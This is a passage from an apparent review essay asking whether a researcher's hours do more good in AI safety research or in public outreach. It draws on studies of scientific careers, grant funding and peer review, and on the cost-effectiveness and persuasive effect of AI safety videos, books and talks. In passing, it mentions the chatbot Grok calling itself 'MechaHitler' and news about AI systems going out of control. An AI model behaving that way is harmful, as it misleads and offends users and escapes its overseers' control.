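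People produced no more work during a streak than at other times, but the work was better, or at least more cited. The shuffling test is good evidence that clusters exist, since it doesn't depend on the model. The 90% figure is less reliable, because a model that allows a temporary rise can fit one to a career that had a few good years by chance.

The data also don't show what causes a streak. A scientist might find an idea that leads to several good papers, join an excellent team, or become famous so that people start citing everything they write. For Ruth, streaks mean that her hours may be worth much more in some years than in others. Spending ten hours a week on outreach would set her research back more during a streak than in an ordinary period. She can't plan around a streak that hasn't started, but if her work is suddenly going unusually well, she has a reason to postpone the video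 series.

### Talent against luck

Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) gave luck a much larger role in *Talent vs Luck*. They simulated 1,000 people over 40 working years. Everyone started with 10 units of success. Each person had a fixed talent between 0 and 1, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.6, with about two thirds of people between 0.5 and 0.7. Five hundred events, half lucky and half unlucky, drifted at random among them. An unlucky event halved a person's success, however talented they were. A lucky event doubled it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

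In the run described in most detail, the 20 most successful people ended with 44% of all the success. The most successful person had a talent of only 0.61 but finished with 2,560 units, after eight more doublings than halvings. The most talented person, at 0.89, had more bad luck than good and finished with 0.625 units. People with more talent than the winner averaged about 20 units, roughly 1/128 of the winner's total.

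This shows that luck can create enormous inequality among people of similar talent, but not that it does so in science, because the assumptions give talent a very small role. Someone with a talent of 0.7 makes use of seven lucky events out of ten, while someone at 0.5 makes use of five. Talent cannot prevent a setback or create an opportunity. Pluchino and colleagues even count having an innovative idea as a lucky event that reaches everyone at random, although having good ideas is a large part of what people mean by scientific talent. It is also unsurprising that the most talented of the 1,000 people did not come first, since only one of the other 999 had to be much luckier.

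The simulation and the model of Sinatra and colleagues differ mainly in how luck accumulates. In the Sinatra model, each paper has its own luck and the results add up, so good and bad draws cancel over a career. In the simulation, each event multiplies everything the person already has, so an early run of luck is never diluted. Luck accumulates in both ways in real careers. One paper's citations don't depend much on how lucky an unrelated paper was, but a lucky paper can lead to a job, and the job to better students and more papers. Pluchino and colleagues cite evidence that people whose surnames come early in the alphabet are more likely to get tenure at top departments, which can affect everything they do afterwards.

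### Why citations can exaggerate differences in value

Citations are unequally distributed partly because researchers find papers through the reference lists of other papers. A paper that already has many citations is therefore easier to find and cite again. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect.

Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, show how unequal citation counts could become even if all scientists were equally able. They assume that the more citations a paper has, the more likely it is to gain another. In a simple version of their model, a paper with no citations has a one in two chance of never getting any, while a paper with nine has a one in eleven chance of getting no more. About one paper in ten then reaches ten citations, and about one in a hundred reaches a hundred. In general, the chance of reaching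 m citations falls roughly as 1/m^(1/a), where a measures how strongly existing citations attract new ones, so a larger a makes very highly cited papers more common.

Their conclusion that the number of citations "seems meaningless as an indicator of scientific value" goes too far. They assumed equal ability, so their model cannot be used to test whether ability matters. It also doesn't explain why one scientist's papers should keep doing better than another's, as they did among the physicists. The model does show that a paper with 100 citations need not be ten times as good as a paper with ten, since it could be slightly better or just earlier.

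80,000 Hours similarly notes that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not. It still expects scientific output to be quite unequal, because research is complex, researchers have a lot of freedom, and any number of people can use a result once it exists. The value of a discovery has no upper limit, unlike the number of meals a cook can make.

Citations can also understate differences in value. If every AI company adopted one of Ruth's tests, engineers might run it for years without citing the paper. Another paper on the same subject might collect hundreds of citations in introductions without changing what anyone does. Researchers also cite work they disagree with. So the distribution of citations roughly shows how unequal attention is within science, but not how unequal the benefits are.

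### What early results predict

Even someone who knew every physicist's Q exactly could not foresee most of the inequality between single papers. In the fitted model, the top 1% of papers receive about 10% of the citations. If everyone wrote the same number of papers, the 1% of physicists with the highest Q would be expected to receive only about 3% of the citations.

In practice, Q has to be estimated from a scientist's earlier papers. Sinatra and colleagues predicted Nobel Prize winners better with early-career estimates of Q than with total citations or the h-index. (A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Predictions based on the number of papers a physicist had written were barely better than chance. They also used Q to predict the h-index, and these predictions were useful but often badly wrong. When they estimated Q from the first 20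 papers, the prediction missed by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of scientists who went on to write over 70 papers.

Predictions look much better in computer science, the field closest to Ruth's. Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016), in *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, used data on 1.7 million authors. Their model accounted for 92% of the variation in authors' h-indices five years ahead and 75% ten years ahead. The best predictor was the current h-index. Predicting a future h-index is easier than it sounds, because an h-index can never fall and old papers keep gaining citations, so even a scientist who did nothing for five years could end up with a higher one.

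Predictions about new work were weaker. Dong and colleagues tried to predict whether a paper would gain enough citations within five years to count towards its leading author's future h-index. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.99 for papers already published and 0.77 for new ones. The author's standing in the paper's topic was the most useful predictor for new papers, while the topic's popularity made no visible difference. Unusual careers were again the hardest to predict, with lower accuracy for authors with a high h-index than for those with a low one.

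Different early signs are useful for predicting different outcomes. The number of papers someone has written is a good predictor of their h-index, while their average citations per paper is a poor one. In the physics data, the reverse appears to be true for Nobel Prizes. This makes sense because a high h-index requires many papers with a respectable number of citations, while one exceptional discovery can be enough for a prize. Ruth's case may be closer to the Nobel Prize if safety depends on a few breakthroughs, or to the h-index if it depends on many reliable tests.

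Some signs of later success appear before a person has published anything. Daniel and Todd cite Agarwal and Gaulé's 2018 study of contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school pupils. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations later on, so ten extra points would be associated with about 55% more citations. The link was almost as strong among contestants who took part in the same year and later earned doctorates from the same university, so high scorers going to better universities doesn't fully explain it. Hardly any gold medallists win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, but they were about a hundred times as likely to win it as people with a doctorate from a top-ten programme.

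Personality tests provide weaker evidence. In Busse and Mansfield's 1984 survey of 568 biologists, chemists and physicists, which Daniel and Todd also cite, commitment to work was associated with more papers and originality with more citations. Results like these describe tendencies in large groups and come from established sciences with recognised journals and prizes. AI safety has no equivalent of the Mathematical Olympiad whose results can be compared with decades of later careers.

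After their review, Daniel and Todd were slightly less confident that extreme differences in performance can be predicted in most fields, though they still thought science was the clearest case. Even in science, the method of Sinatra and colleagues can't estimate a scientist's Q from their first six years of papers until sixteen years into their career, because the last of those papers needs ten years to collect its citations. For a safety researcher who started in 2020, the estimate would be ready in 2036.

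## How unequal are the results of research grants, and can reviewers foresee them?

Funders cannot wait until 2036 to learn how good a safety researcher is, so they judge proposals. A grant resembles Ruth's choice more closely than a whole career does because, like her ten hours a week, it supports one piece of work for a limited period. The results of grants could be very unequal even if the money caused few of them, and even if no reviewer could have picked the best projects in advance. It therefore takes separate evidence to show how unequal the results are, what difference the money made, and whether reviewers can foresee the best projects. Most of this evidence comes from medicine.

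### How much grants differ

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. About half of its funding for outside researchers goes to R01 grants, which each support a particular project. In 2015 two economists published an analysis of 137,215 R01 grants from 1980 to 2008. They linked each grant to the papers that acknowledged it within five years, and counted those papers' citations up to 2013. The median grant had 116 citations, while the mean was 291.

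If citations per grant followed a log-normal distribution with a mean two and a half times the median, the top 1% of grants would receive about 17% of all citations, and the top 10% just over half. Career citations among physicists are far less unequal, with the top 1% of physicists receiving 7.2%. Some of the inequality between grants is unrelated to the quality of the work, because papers from a 1985 grant had decades to collect citations while papers from a 2008 grant had only a few years, and some fields cite more than others.

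Exceptional results were rare. On average, every 20 grants led to about one paper in the most-cited 0.1% of its year. Most grants did not lead directly to a patent, although companies often hold patents that cite the resulting papers.

Many grants also produce few papers of any kind. Nakajima, Shudo and Masuda (2022), in *Higher-order rich-club phenomenon in collaborative research grant networks*, matched awards from the US National Science Foundation to papers that acknowledged them. Only half of the 14,081 grants shared between institutions, and only 28% of the 148,795 other awards, had five or more papers. These shares are probably too low, because the database recorded few acknowledgements before August 2008 and the newest awards had had little time to produce papers. Nakajima and colleagues excluded every grant with fewer than five papers because an average over so few papers can be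 extreme, so their results describe only the more productive grants.

### What a grant adds

A paper that acknowledges a grant might have been published without it. In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied how much a grant adds, using all NIH R01 applications from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. The NIH mostly funds applications in order of their review scores until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the funding line have almost the same score, so any large difference in their later work is probably due to the grant.

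The NIH sometimes makes exceptions to its funding cutoff, and it may make them for applicants who would have done well anyway, which could bias a simple comparison of winners with losers. Jacob and Lefgren therefore predicted who would get the money from which side of the cutoff their score fell on, and used that prediction to estimate the effect of the grant. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%, which implies that a similar applicant without the grant would have published about 14 papers.

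By contrast, six papers acknowledge a typical R01 grant, and crediting the grant with all six would overstate its effect several times over. Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere. If so, the NIH's money may do more good than their estimate suggests, because a funder that supports a rejected applicant can't give the same money to a third researcher. Their estimate would not include the papers that the third researcher would have written.

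Results from other funding schemes vary. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* reports that a Russian scheme for young medical researchers had no effect on papers or citations. Among the other studies it cites, the largest difference was six more papers for physicists who won grants than for unsuccessful applicants. None of the funders in these studies assigned grants at random, so their choice of researchers could explain part of the difference.

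Larger grants do not seem to produce proportionally better results. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from Canada's main funder of natural science and engineering. They counted each researcher's papers, citations and highly cited papers over a four-year period, along with the citations to their most cited paper. All four measures rose only weakly with funding, and generally at a falling rate, so researchers with large grants had less impact per dollar. Researchers who also had money from the national health research funder were no more productive than those who did not.

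Fortin and Currie argue that large grants to a few elite researchers make sense only if impact accelerates with grant size. Funders probably give more to researchers they think are better, which would make money look more effective than it is, so the weak relationship between funding and impact is more striking. But their study compares different researchers, so it cannot show what would happen if a funder doubled one researcher's grant. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also sets out a case for concentrating money: scientific output is very unequal, past performance predicts future performance, and some work needs a telescope or particle accelerator that many small grants could not buy.

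Research groups may also have a minimum useful size. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* describes earlier evidence that a group needs around five to eight members, but no conclusive evidence that growing beyond that makes it more efficient.

### How well reviewers predict results

At the NIH, one to three reviewers read each application first, and the panel rejects 40 to 50% without further discussion. The whole panel discusses and scores the rest. The NIH then converts each application's average score into a percentile that ranks it against others reviewed by the same panel, with 0 as the best.

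The two economists who analysed R01 grants found that these scores predict results. Among grants from the same panel and year, a score ten points worse was associated with about 20% fewer citations. After the economists adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers and citations, career stage, previous grants and institution, a score ten points worse still predicted 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. Reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs, rather than just favouring famous scientists, whose papers attract citations anyway.

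The scores were especially informative about unusually successful work. A ten-point difference in score was associated with a 19% difference in the number of papers in the top 1% by citations, 22% in the top 0.1%, and 14% in patents. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, Lefgren welcomed the results as evidence that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

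Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-examined the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variance in citations. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% had no citations.

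Both results can be true because predicting an average is much easier than predicting a single case. On the line that Fang and colleagues fitted to their data, expected citations fall by about 10 with each percentile point, so a grant at the 5th percentile would be expected to get almost 100 more citations than a grant at the 15th. But the citation counts of grants with the same score have a standard deviation of about 600, which is much larger than that difference.

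A funder of a thousand projects could still benefit from the scores. If it chose the better-scored half of these applications instead of a random half, it could expect about 50 more citations per grant, roughly a sixth of the average. Ruth, who has only one proposal, would learn very little from its exact score. The share of variance explained is also a harsh test when results are heavy-tailed, because a few huge successes account for much of the variance and even a good forecast of the average will miss them.

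Fang and colleagues go further, saying that scores between 3 and 20 cannot identify the most productive applications. Part of their evidence is that grants with neighbouring scores did not differ significantly. But with about 5,000 grants at each score, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two neighbours by about 12 citations. That is more than the 10 they were looking for, so their test could easily miss a steady trend. Their claim that the very best scores stand out is better supported, since the economists also found that scores were most informative at the top.

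Neither analysis included unfunded applications, so they couldn't show directly how many good projects the NIH rejected. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider evidence in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* and found that reviewers of the same proposal agree little, if at all. Most studies found that reviewers' scores predict citations weakly or not at all. Reviewers may be able to separate sound proposals from flawed ones, but they have more trouble ranking the best.

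Schweiger and colleagues also report that the best rejected proposals do as well on average as the accepted ones. But if researchers identify the "best" rejected proposals by their later citations, they are comparing the most cited proposals from a large pool with all the proposals in a small one. The rejected group could then look good even if reviewers had chosen well.

Fang and colleagues suggest that panels should identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among them by lottery or by the funder's priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its programmes. A lottery would save some reviewing time, but reviewing is a small part of the cost. Schweiger and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that applicants bear 85% of the cost, and studies in which scientists reported spending 25 to 50 days on a single proposal. At eight hours a day, that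 is as much time as Ruth would give the video series in 20 to 40 weeks. Shorter applications could save much more time than a lottery.

### Applicants who narrowly missed

If reviewers cannot reliably rank the best applications, many rejected applicants must be as good as those who get the money. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed junior scientists for ten years. All had applied for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005 and scored within five points of the funding line. The 561 who narrowly won and the 623 who narrowly missed had similar records beforehand, with no significant difference in any of ten characteristics. The winners' grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

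Among those who continued to seek or hold NIH grants, the two groups published about the same number of papers per person. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who missed were hits (in the top 5% by citations for their field and year), compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Those who missed also averaged 18.8% more citations per paper, even though they had received $270,000 less per person from the NIH. They remained ahead in the second five years.

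These figures leave out people who gave up. A year after the decision, the share still active in the NIH system was about 11 percentage points lower among rejected applicants than among funded ones. If rejection drove away the weaker scientists, those who stayed would look better as a group even if rejection had improved nobody's work.

To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners from the comparison until the same fraction of both groups remained. They removed winners with many papers and few hits, which raised the hit rate of the remaining winners by more than ordinary dropout probably would. The scientists who had missed out on a grant still had a higher hit rate. However, the test assumes that anyone who would carry on after a rejection would also carry on after winning a grant.

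Wang and colleagues conclude that the setback itself probably improved the survivors' work. They checked whether the survivors had changed institution, moved to new topics or found better collaborators, and none of these explained the difference. Greater effort might explain it, but they couldn't measure that. When they used the funding line to estimate the effect of a near miss, as Jacob and Lefgren had done for grants, the survivors' papers had 34% more citations, with a p-value of 0.046. That is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

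Rejection did not clearly benefit the group as a whole. If everyone who left had published nothing more, the loss of their work would offset more than half of the survivors' lead in hits. The study also covers only people who came close to winning, so it does not show that an applicant with a very poor score should persist. But a narrow miss on Ruth's next proposal would not be a sign that her research is worthless and that she belongs in outreach.

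### Paying for long shots

Some funders accept that most of their grants will fail. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that a small number of enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does, and that they make up for many failures. In a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017), he called hits-based giving a consistent theme of its work.

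A grant with a 5% chance of success is worth making if success would do more than 20 times as much good as the same money could do elsewhere. Reviewers need to tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance, because this changes the value of the grant fivefold, and they need a rough idea of how much good a success would do, but they don't have to know which grants will succeed. Reviewers who choose the proposals with the highest estimates will also tend to choose the ones they have overestimated.

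Funders are slow to discover such mistakes from experience. If each grant has a 5% chance of success, 20 grants in a row will all fail about 36% of the time. If the chance is really 1%, they will all fail about 82% of the time. Twenty failures are therefore only weak evidence that the funder has been too optimistic, and a funder with poor judgement can keep expecting a big success for years.

Long shots also call for a different way of combining reviewers' opinions. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that critics often accuse science funders of being too conservative, and that one explanation is funders' typical use of a simple average of the reviews. Suppose three reviewers each give one proposal 6 out of 10, while another proposal gets 10, 7 and 1. Both average 6, which hides a disagreement that a funder would want to investigate. The second proposal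 may be the more promising long shot, because one expert thinks it is outstanding, or it may be a bad idea that fooled one reviewer.

Some evidence supports the complaint about conservatism. Schweiger and colleagues cite a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research, mainly in the first stage, when panel members saw only a short project description and a CV. They also cite a life sciences study that found more breakthroughs under programmes that reward long-term success than under short grants with fixed deliverables. They caution that the bias against risky work needs more research. However, NIH scores predicted the most-cited papers better than they predicted total citations, so panels have some ability to recognise exceptional work.

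None of this shows how often hits-based giving succeeds. Karnofsky had described what he suspected about philanthropy. In December 2016, Wildeford proposed a study to count actual successes in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 for someone to carry it out.

### What became of AI safety grants

The Long-Term Future Fund supports projects intended to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety research and outreach. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019), its managers chose that round's 21 grantees through independent voting and discussion. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) examined the outcomes of grants from this round and the November 2018 round, at least two years later. He rated 23 grants worth $803,650 and excluded another five worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest.

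| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with little information had also done well, the figure would be 74%. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to those 11 grants (41%). He found that success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might be about right for a funder that takes risks.

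The ratings depend heavily on one person's judgement. Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, and consulted few other people. When he followed up on some grants with no visible results, he found that the grantees had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. Outsiders cannot check most of the ratings, because he published only two of his grant assessments. He shared all of them with some of the fund's managers, but kept the rest from the public because a mistaken verdict could hurt the grantee.

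The review doesn't test hits-based giving either. Sempere compared each project with what he thought the fund could have expected of it, so a modest project that went well could get the top rating, while a long shot that failed as expected might get the lowest. His sample is also too small to show how often rare successes occur. If each of the 23 grants had a 5% chance of a huge success, there would be none about 31% of the time.

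Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, which agrees with the research on scientists. He takes this to suggest a model in which people first do the work for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later. He says the model has tradeoffs but doesn't name them. One is presumably that funders would miss talented beginners who cannot afford to work unpaid. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists a new team of managers, so his ratings may be a poor guide to how well the fund chose later.

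One of the two assessments Sempere published concerns outreach. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated that each view cost about 7 cents, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and rated the grant more successful than expected. He thought the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, and he could not tell whether they had.

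## What does public outreach by researchers achieve?

Sempere could count the views of Robert Miles's videos but could not tell what the viewers did afterwards. Most evidence on outreach has the same gap. A video affects AI safety only if people watch it, some of them change their minds, and some of those act differently as a result. There is plenty of data on how many people watch. A few small experiments measure whether people change their minds, mostly within minutes of seeing the message, and very few people have tried to count what the audience did afterwards.

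### What a dollar of video buys

Manifund, a funding platform, has paid for several series of AI safety videos. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, who chooses some of its grants, worked with Manifund's Austin Chen to compare what different channels achieved for their money. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, measured this in quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM):

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

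The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a random person and higher for people with more influence or talent, up to perhaps a billion if the US president is the only viewer. Qf, the fidelity of the message, is how well a minute of the video conveys something important, relative to the average Miles video. Qm, the alignment of the message with what the rater wants viewers to hear, ranges from 1 down to −1 for a video that argues the opposite.

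Suppose 100,000 people click on a ten-minute video and watch a third of it on average. That makes about 333,000 viewer-minutes. If Qa is 4, Qf is 0.5 and Qm is 0.75, the video produces 500,000 QAVM. If it cost $2,500 to make, that is 200 QAVM per dollar.

Abramovitch thought that good channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. For comparison, he calculated that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and that YouTube advertising would buy about 8. He counted creators' unpaid time as a cost and subtracted their income from advertising and sponsorship. Subtracting income helped AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, the two channels he singled out as most cost-effective, because both earn money. Rational Animations, an animation studio, had the most views but ranked eighth in cost-effectiveness because it had spent $4.4 million, more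 than all the others combined.

A commenter used the same data to rank ten channels, first by views per dollar and then by a score that combined views with viewing time. The last column of this table is approximate because it was calculated backwards from the combined scores.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 20 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 350 |
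| AI Species | 35 | 340 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 170 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 240 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 30 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 60 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 30 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |

Views per dollar differed by a factor of about 200 between the best and worst channels, but minutes watched per dollar differed by a factor of only about 20. The channel with the most views per dollar was among the worst for minutes watched per dollar, because its TikTok clips are short.

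At least three of the ten entries were badly wrong. Trazzi, who also runs The Inside View, reported that his TikTok clips got about 160 minutes per dollar, not 18. He also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and that the podcast had about 1 million. Miles replied that the study had missed most of his audience, because his videos for another channel, Computerphile, had about twice as much viewing time as his own channel. His corrections would raise his figure from about 30 minutes per dollar to between 140 and 480. The higher figure counts only the roughly $300,000 he received in grants. The lower one uses Abramovitch's cost estimate of $1 million, which Chen defended as including the pay Miles had forgone.

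The quality weights are even less certain. Abramovitch set them himself after watching many of the videos and talking to Chen and others. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, three times that of Rational Animations, partly because he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and they all thought of Miles first. Most of them were people he met in San Francisco at a shared workspace and a weekly social event. Trazzi objected that Miles came to mind first because he had been making such videos the longest. Trazzi's three weights for his own channels multiply to 1.0 for TikTok and 2.7 for The Inside View, compared with Abramovitch's 0.1 and 0.2. Trazzi has an obvious interest in a higher score, but Abramovitch has no data showing that his own numbers are better. The two sets of scores for Trazzi's channels differ by about as much as most channels in the table differ from each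 other.

The formula also treats every minute as equally valuable, so one person watching for an hour counts the same as 30 people watching for two minutes each. A viewer's hundredth minute probably adds much less than the first, which would favour short clips. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on something they watched for under a minute. Advertisers seem to agree with him. The maker of AI Species says they pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips than for long videos. But advertisers are paying for sales, and a clip that introduces millions of people to an idea may be useful even if none of them buys anything.

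These figures are all averages for channels that survived long enough for someone to notice them. A channel that closed after three videos with 200 views each would not appear in the table. The ten hours Ruth has been asked to give a video channel might go into one as successful as AI Species or into a series that nobody watches, so the average for well-known channels is too optimistic a forecast for this one.

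### A few videos get most of the views

Audience size varies widely even within a single channel. Three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war drew about 12 million of the 17 million views on the Future of Life Institute's channel.

The makers of a video often cannot tell in advance how well it will do. 80,000 Hours started the channel AI in Context in 2025 and expected its first long video, about a scenario called *AI 2027*, to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December it had 8.9 million. The second, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", got 2.7 million. The team spent about the same staff time on each, and the second video held viewers' attention for longer. Including staff time, the first cost about $160,000, or 11 cents per viewing hour, and the second about $174,000, or roughly 40 cents per viewing hour.

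Two big successes in a row suggest skill as well as luck. The team credits its cinematic style, storytelling and presenter, but 80,000 Hours also announced the first video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, help that a new channel would not normally get. YouTube's recommendations probably magnify small differences in quality. In Trazzi's experience, a video that is 10% better gets far more than 10% extra promotion. As with citations, a hundredfold gap in views may therefore reflect a smaller gap in quality.

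A view is also a very weak form of attention. Trazzi's most popular TikTok clip had 1.4 million views, but about 217,000 people watched it to the end and 11,000 (less than 1% of the views) began following his account. 80,000 Hours thinks an hour spent watching its videos could be worth anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 as much as an hour spent reading its website. That range spans a factor of 100, while the cost of an hour of watching differs by a factor of about four between its two videos.

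Books reach fewer people but hold their attention for longer. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, was the organisation's major attempt to warn policymakers and the general public. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, it was an instant New York Times bestseller, and The New Yorker and The Guardian put it among their best books of the year. At one point before publication, it had about 5,000 advance orders. If each of those buyers read for 1,000 minutes, Abramovitch's rough figure for a book, they would have read for 5 million minutes, compared with the roughly 84 million minutes people spent watching the first AI in Context video.

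The book's influence probably depends more on the publicity around it than on the number of readers. Soares toured with it and spoke at Harvard, and in February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. They might have met Sanders without the book, though, so it is hard to know how much the book contributed.

Ruth would not make a whole video herself. 80,000 Hours spent about 450 staff hours on each of its first two, so ten hours from an outside researcher would have been about 2% of the work. Her share of the credit for reaching the audience would be smaller than that if the video would have been equally good without her, and larger if she caught a mistake that would have discredited it. The team considers scriptwriting its main bottleneck and says it needs good research behind a script, so a researcher may help more by spending an afternoon on the script than a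 week on filming.

### Do messages change minds?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, has run several experiments on the effects of outreach. Its *Paper Summary* describes one with 500 American and Dutch adults, recruited online in December 2022. Each person read one article or watched one video about the danger of AI, and answered the same questions before and afterwards. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. They also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction, and about 40% added AI to the list or moved it up afterwards. That share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

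The 40% probably overstates the effect, because the Observatory counted people who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down. Somebody whose answers changed at random would count as a success whenever the change moved AI up. The average probability estimate avoids this problem. But the Observatory had no control group of people who read about something else, and participants who have just read an article about extinction can easily guess which answer the researchers want.

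The Observatory tested seven more articles and videos on 350 Americans in April 2023 and reported the results in *AI X-risk in the News*. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a moratorium raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 percentage points. Another *TIME* article, by the Observatory's director and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. The Observatory noticed that items from outlets that participants trusted, such as The Economist, tended to have larger effects than items from Fox News. However, each outlet published a different item, so the content could explain the difference. Only 50 people saw each item, and with groups that small, chance alone would typically shift the gap between two outlets by about ten points on the measure that averaged 40% in the first study.

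Even very short texts seem to have some effect. In a pilot study, Wilson gave 100 people one of four three-minute explanations of AI risk. 79% of them then said they were more concerned, and about as many said they were more in favour of regulation. But he asked people only afterwards whether their views had changed, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and family. He also took a statistic that measures differences between the four texts as proof that the texts worked, and those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

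A live talk by a researcher is closest to what Ruth might do. In March 2026, Soares presented the argument of MIRI's book at Harvard, and Greg Kestin, a physicist there, raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the hour-long event and matched the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies faced little interference, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

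| Familiarity with the argument | People | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 points |

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, and none of them lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but that is too few people to show that experts tend to lower their estimates. The audience was also more worried than the general public before Soares spoke, with 93% agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study has no control group, and one of its two authors gave the talk.

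None of these experiments tested the same people again weeks later. The Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. In an online discussion of Abramovitch's study, the Observatory's founder assumed that 22% would last and estimated that its media work had changed the minds of about 1.8 million people. He estimated the audience mostly from newspaper circulation and admitted that his figure for it might be too high. The experiments had paid people to read each article, while most newspaper subscribers skip most of the paper.

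Surveys of the general public can show whether views have lasted, but not what caused them. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans mentioned AI when asked to list three events that could cause human extinction. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. With samples of about 300 people, the rise over the whole period is very likely real. The author suspects that faster progress in AI and news about AI systems out of control caused the latest increase. If so, much of the change in public opinion would have happened without any scientist giving a talk, though reporters may have relied on researchers to explain those events.

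### From belief to action

People can believe that a risk is serious without worrying about it much. In a 2023 survey that Wilson cites, 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while 72% worried about AI little or not at all. Wilson concludes that people have not understood the implications and that outreach should explain them. But people may also understand the danger and still worry more about their rent or their health, in which case another video that raises their probability estimate would change little.

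In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi argued that action should be the measure of success. His main example is a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged viewers throughout to email their elected representatives. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI, which runs the emailing tool, had 1.4 million views but led to many fewer emails, according to people at the two organisations. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views. By Abramovitch's measure, the second video would probably look far better.

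Trazzi proposed replacing viewer-minutes with

views × Qa × Qf × Qm × actions per view × Qn × Qo,

where Qn is higher for neglected kinds of video and Qo is higher for original ones. This formula has problems of its own. A video that doesn't ask for any action scores zero, even if it is the first thing a future researcher ever sees about AI risk. The formula may also count the audience twice, because influential or committed viewers raise Qa and are probably more likely to act as well. It treats an email and a change of career as one action each unless someone gives them different weights. Trazzi himself warned that counting actions could be short-sighted, since a video may start a change of career that takes years.

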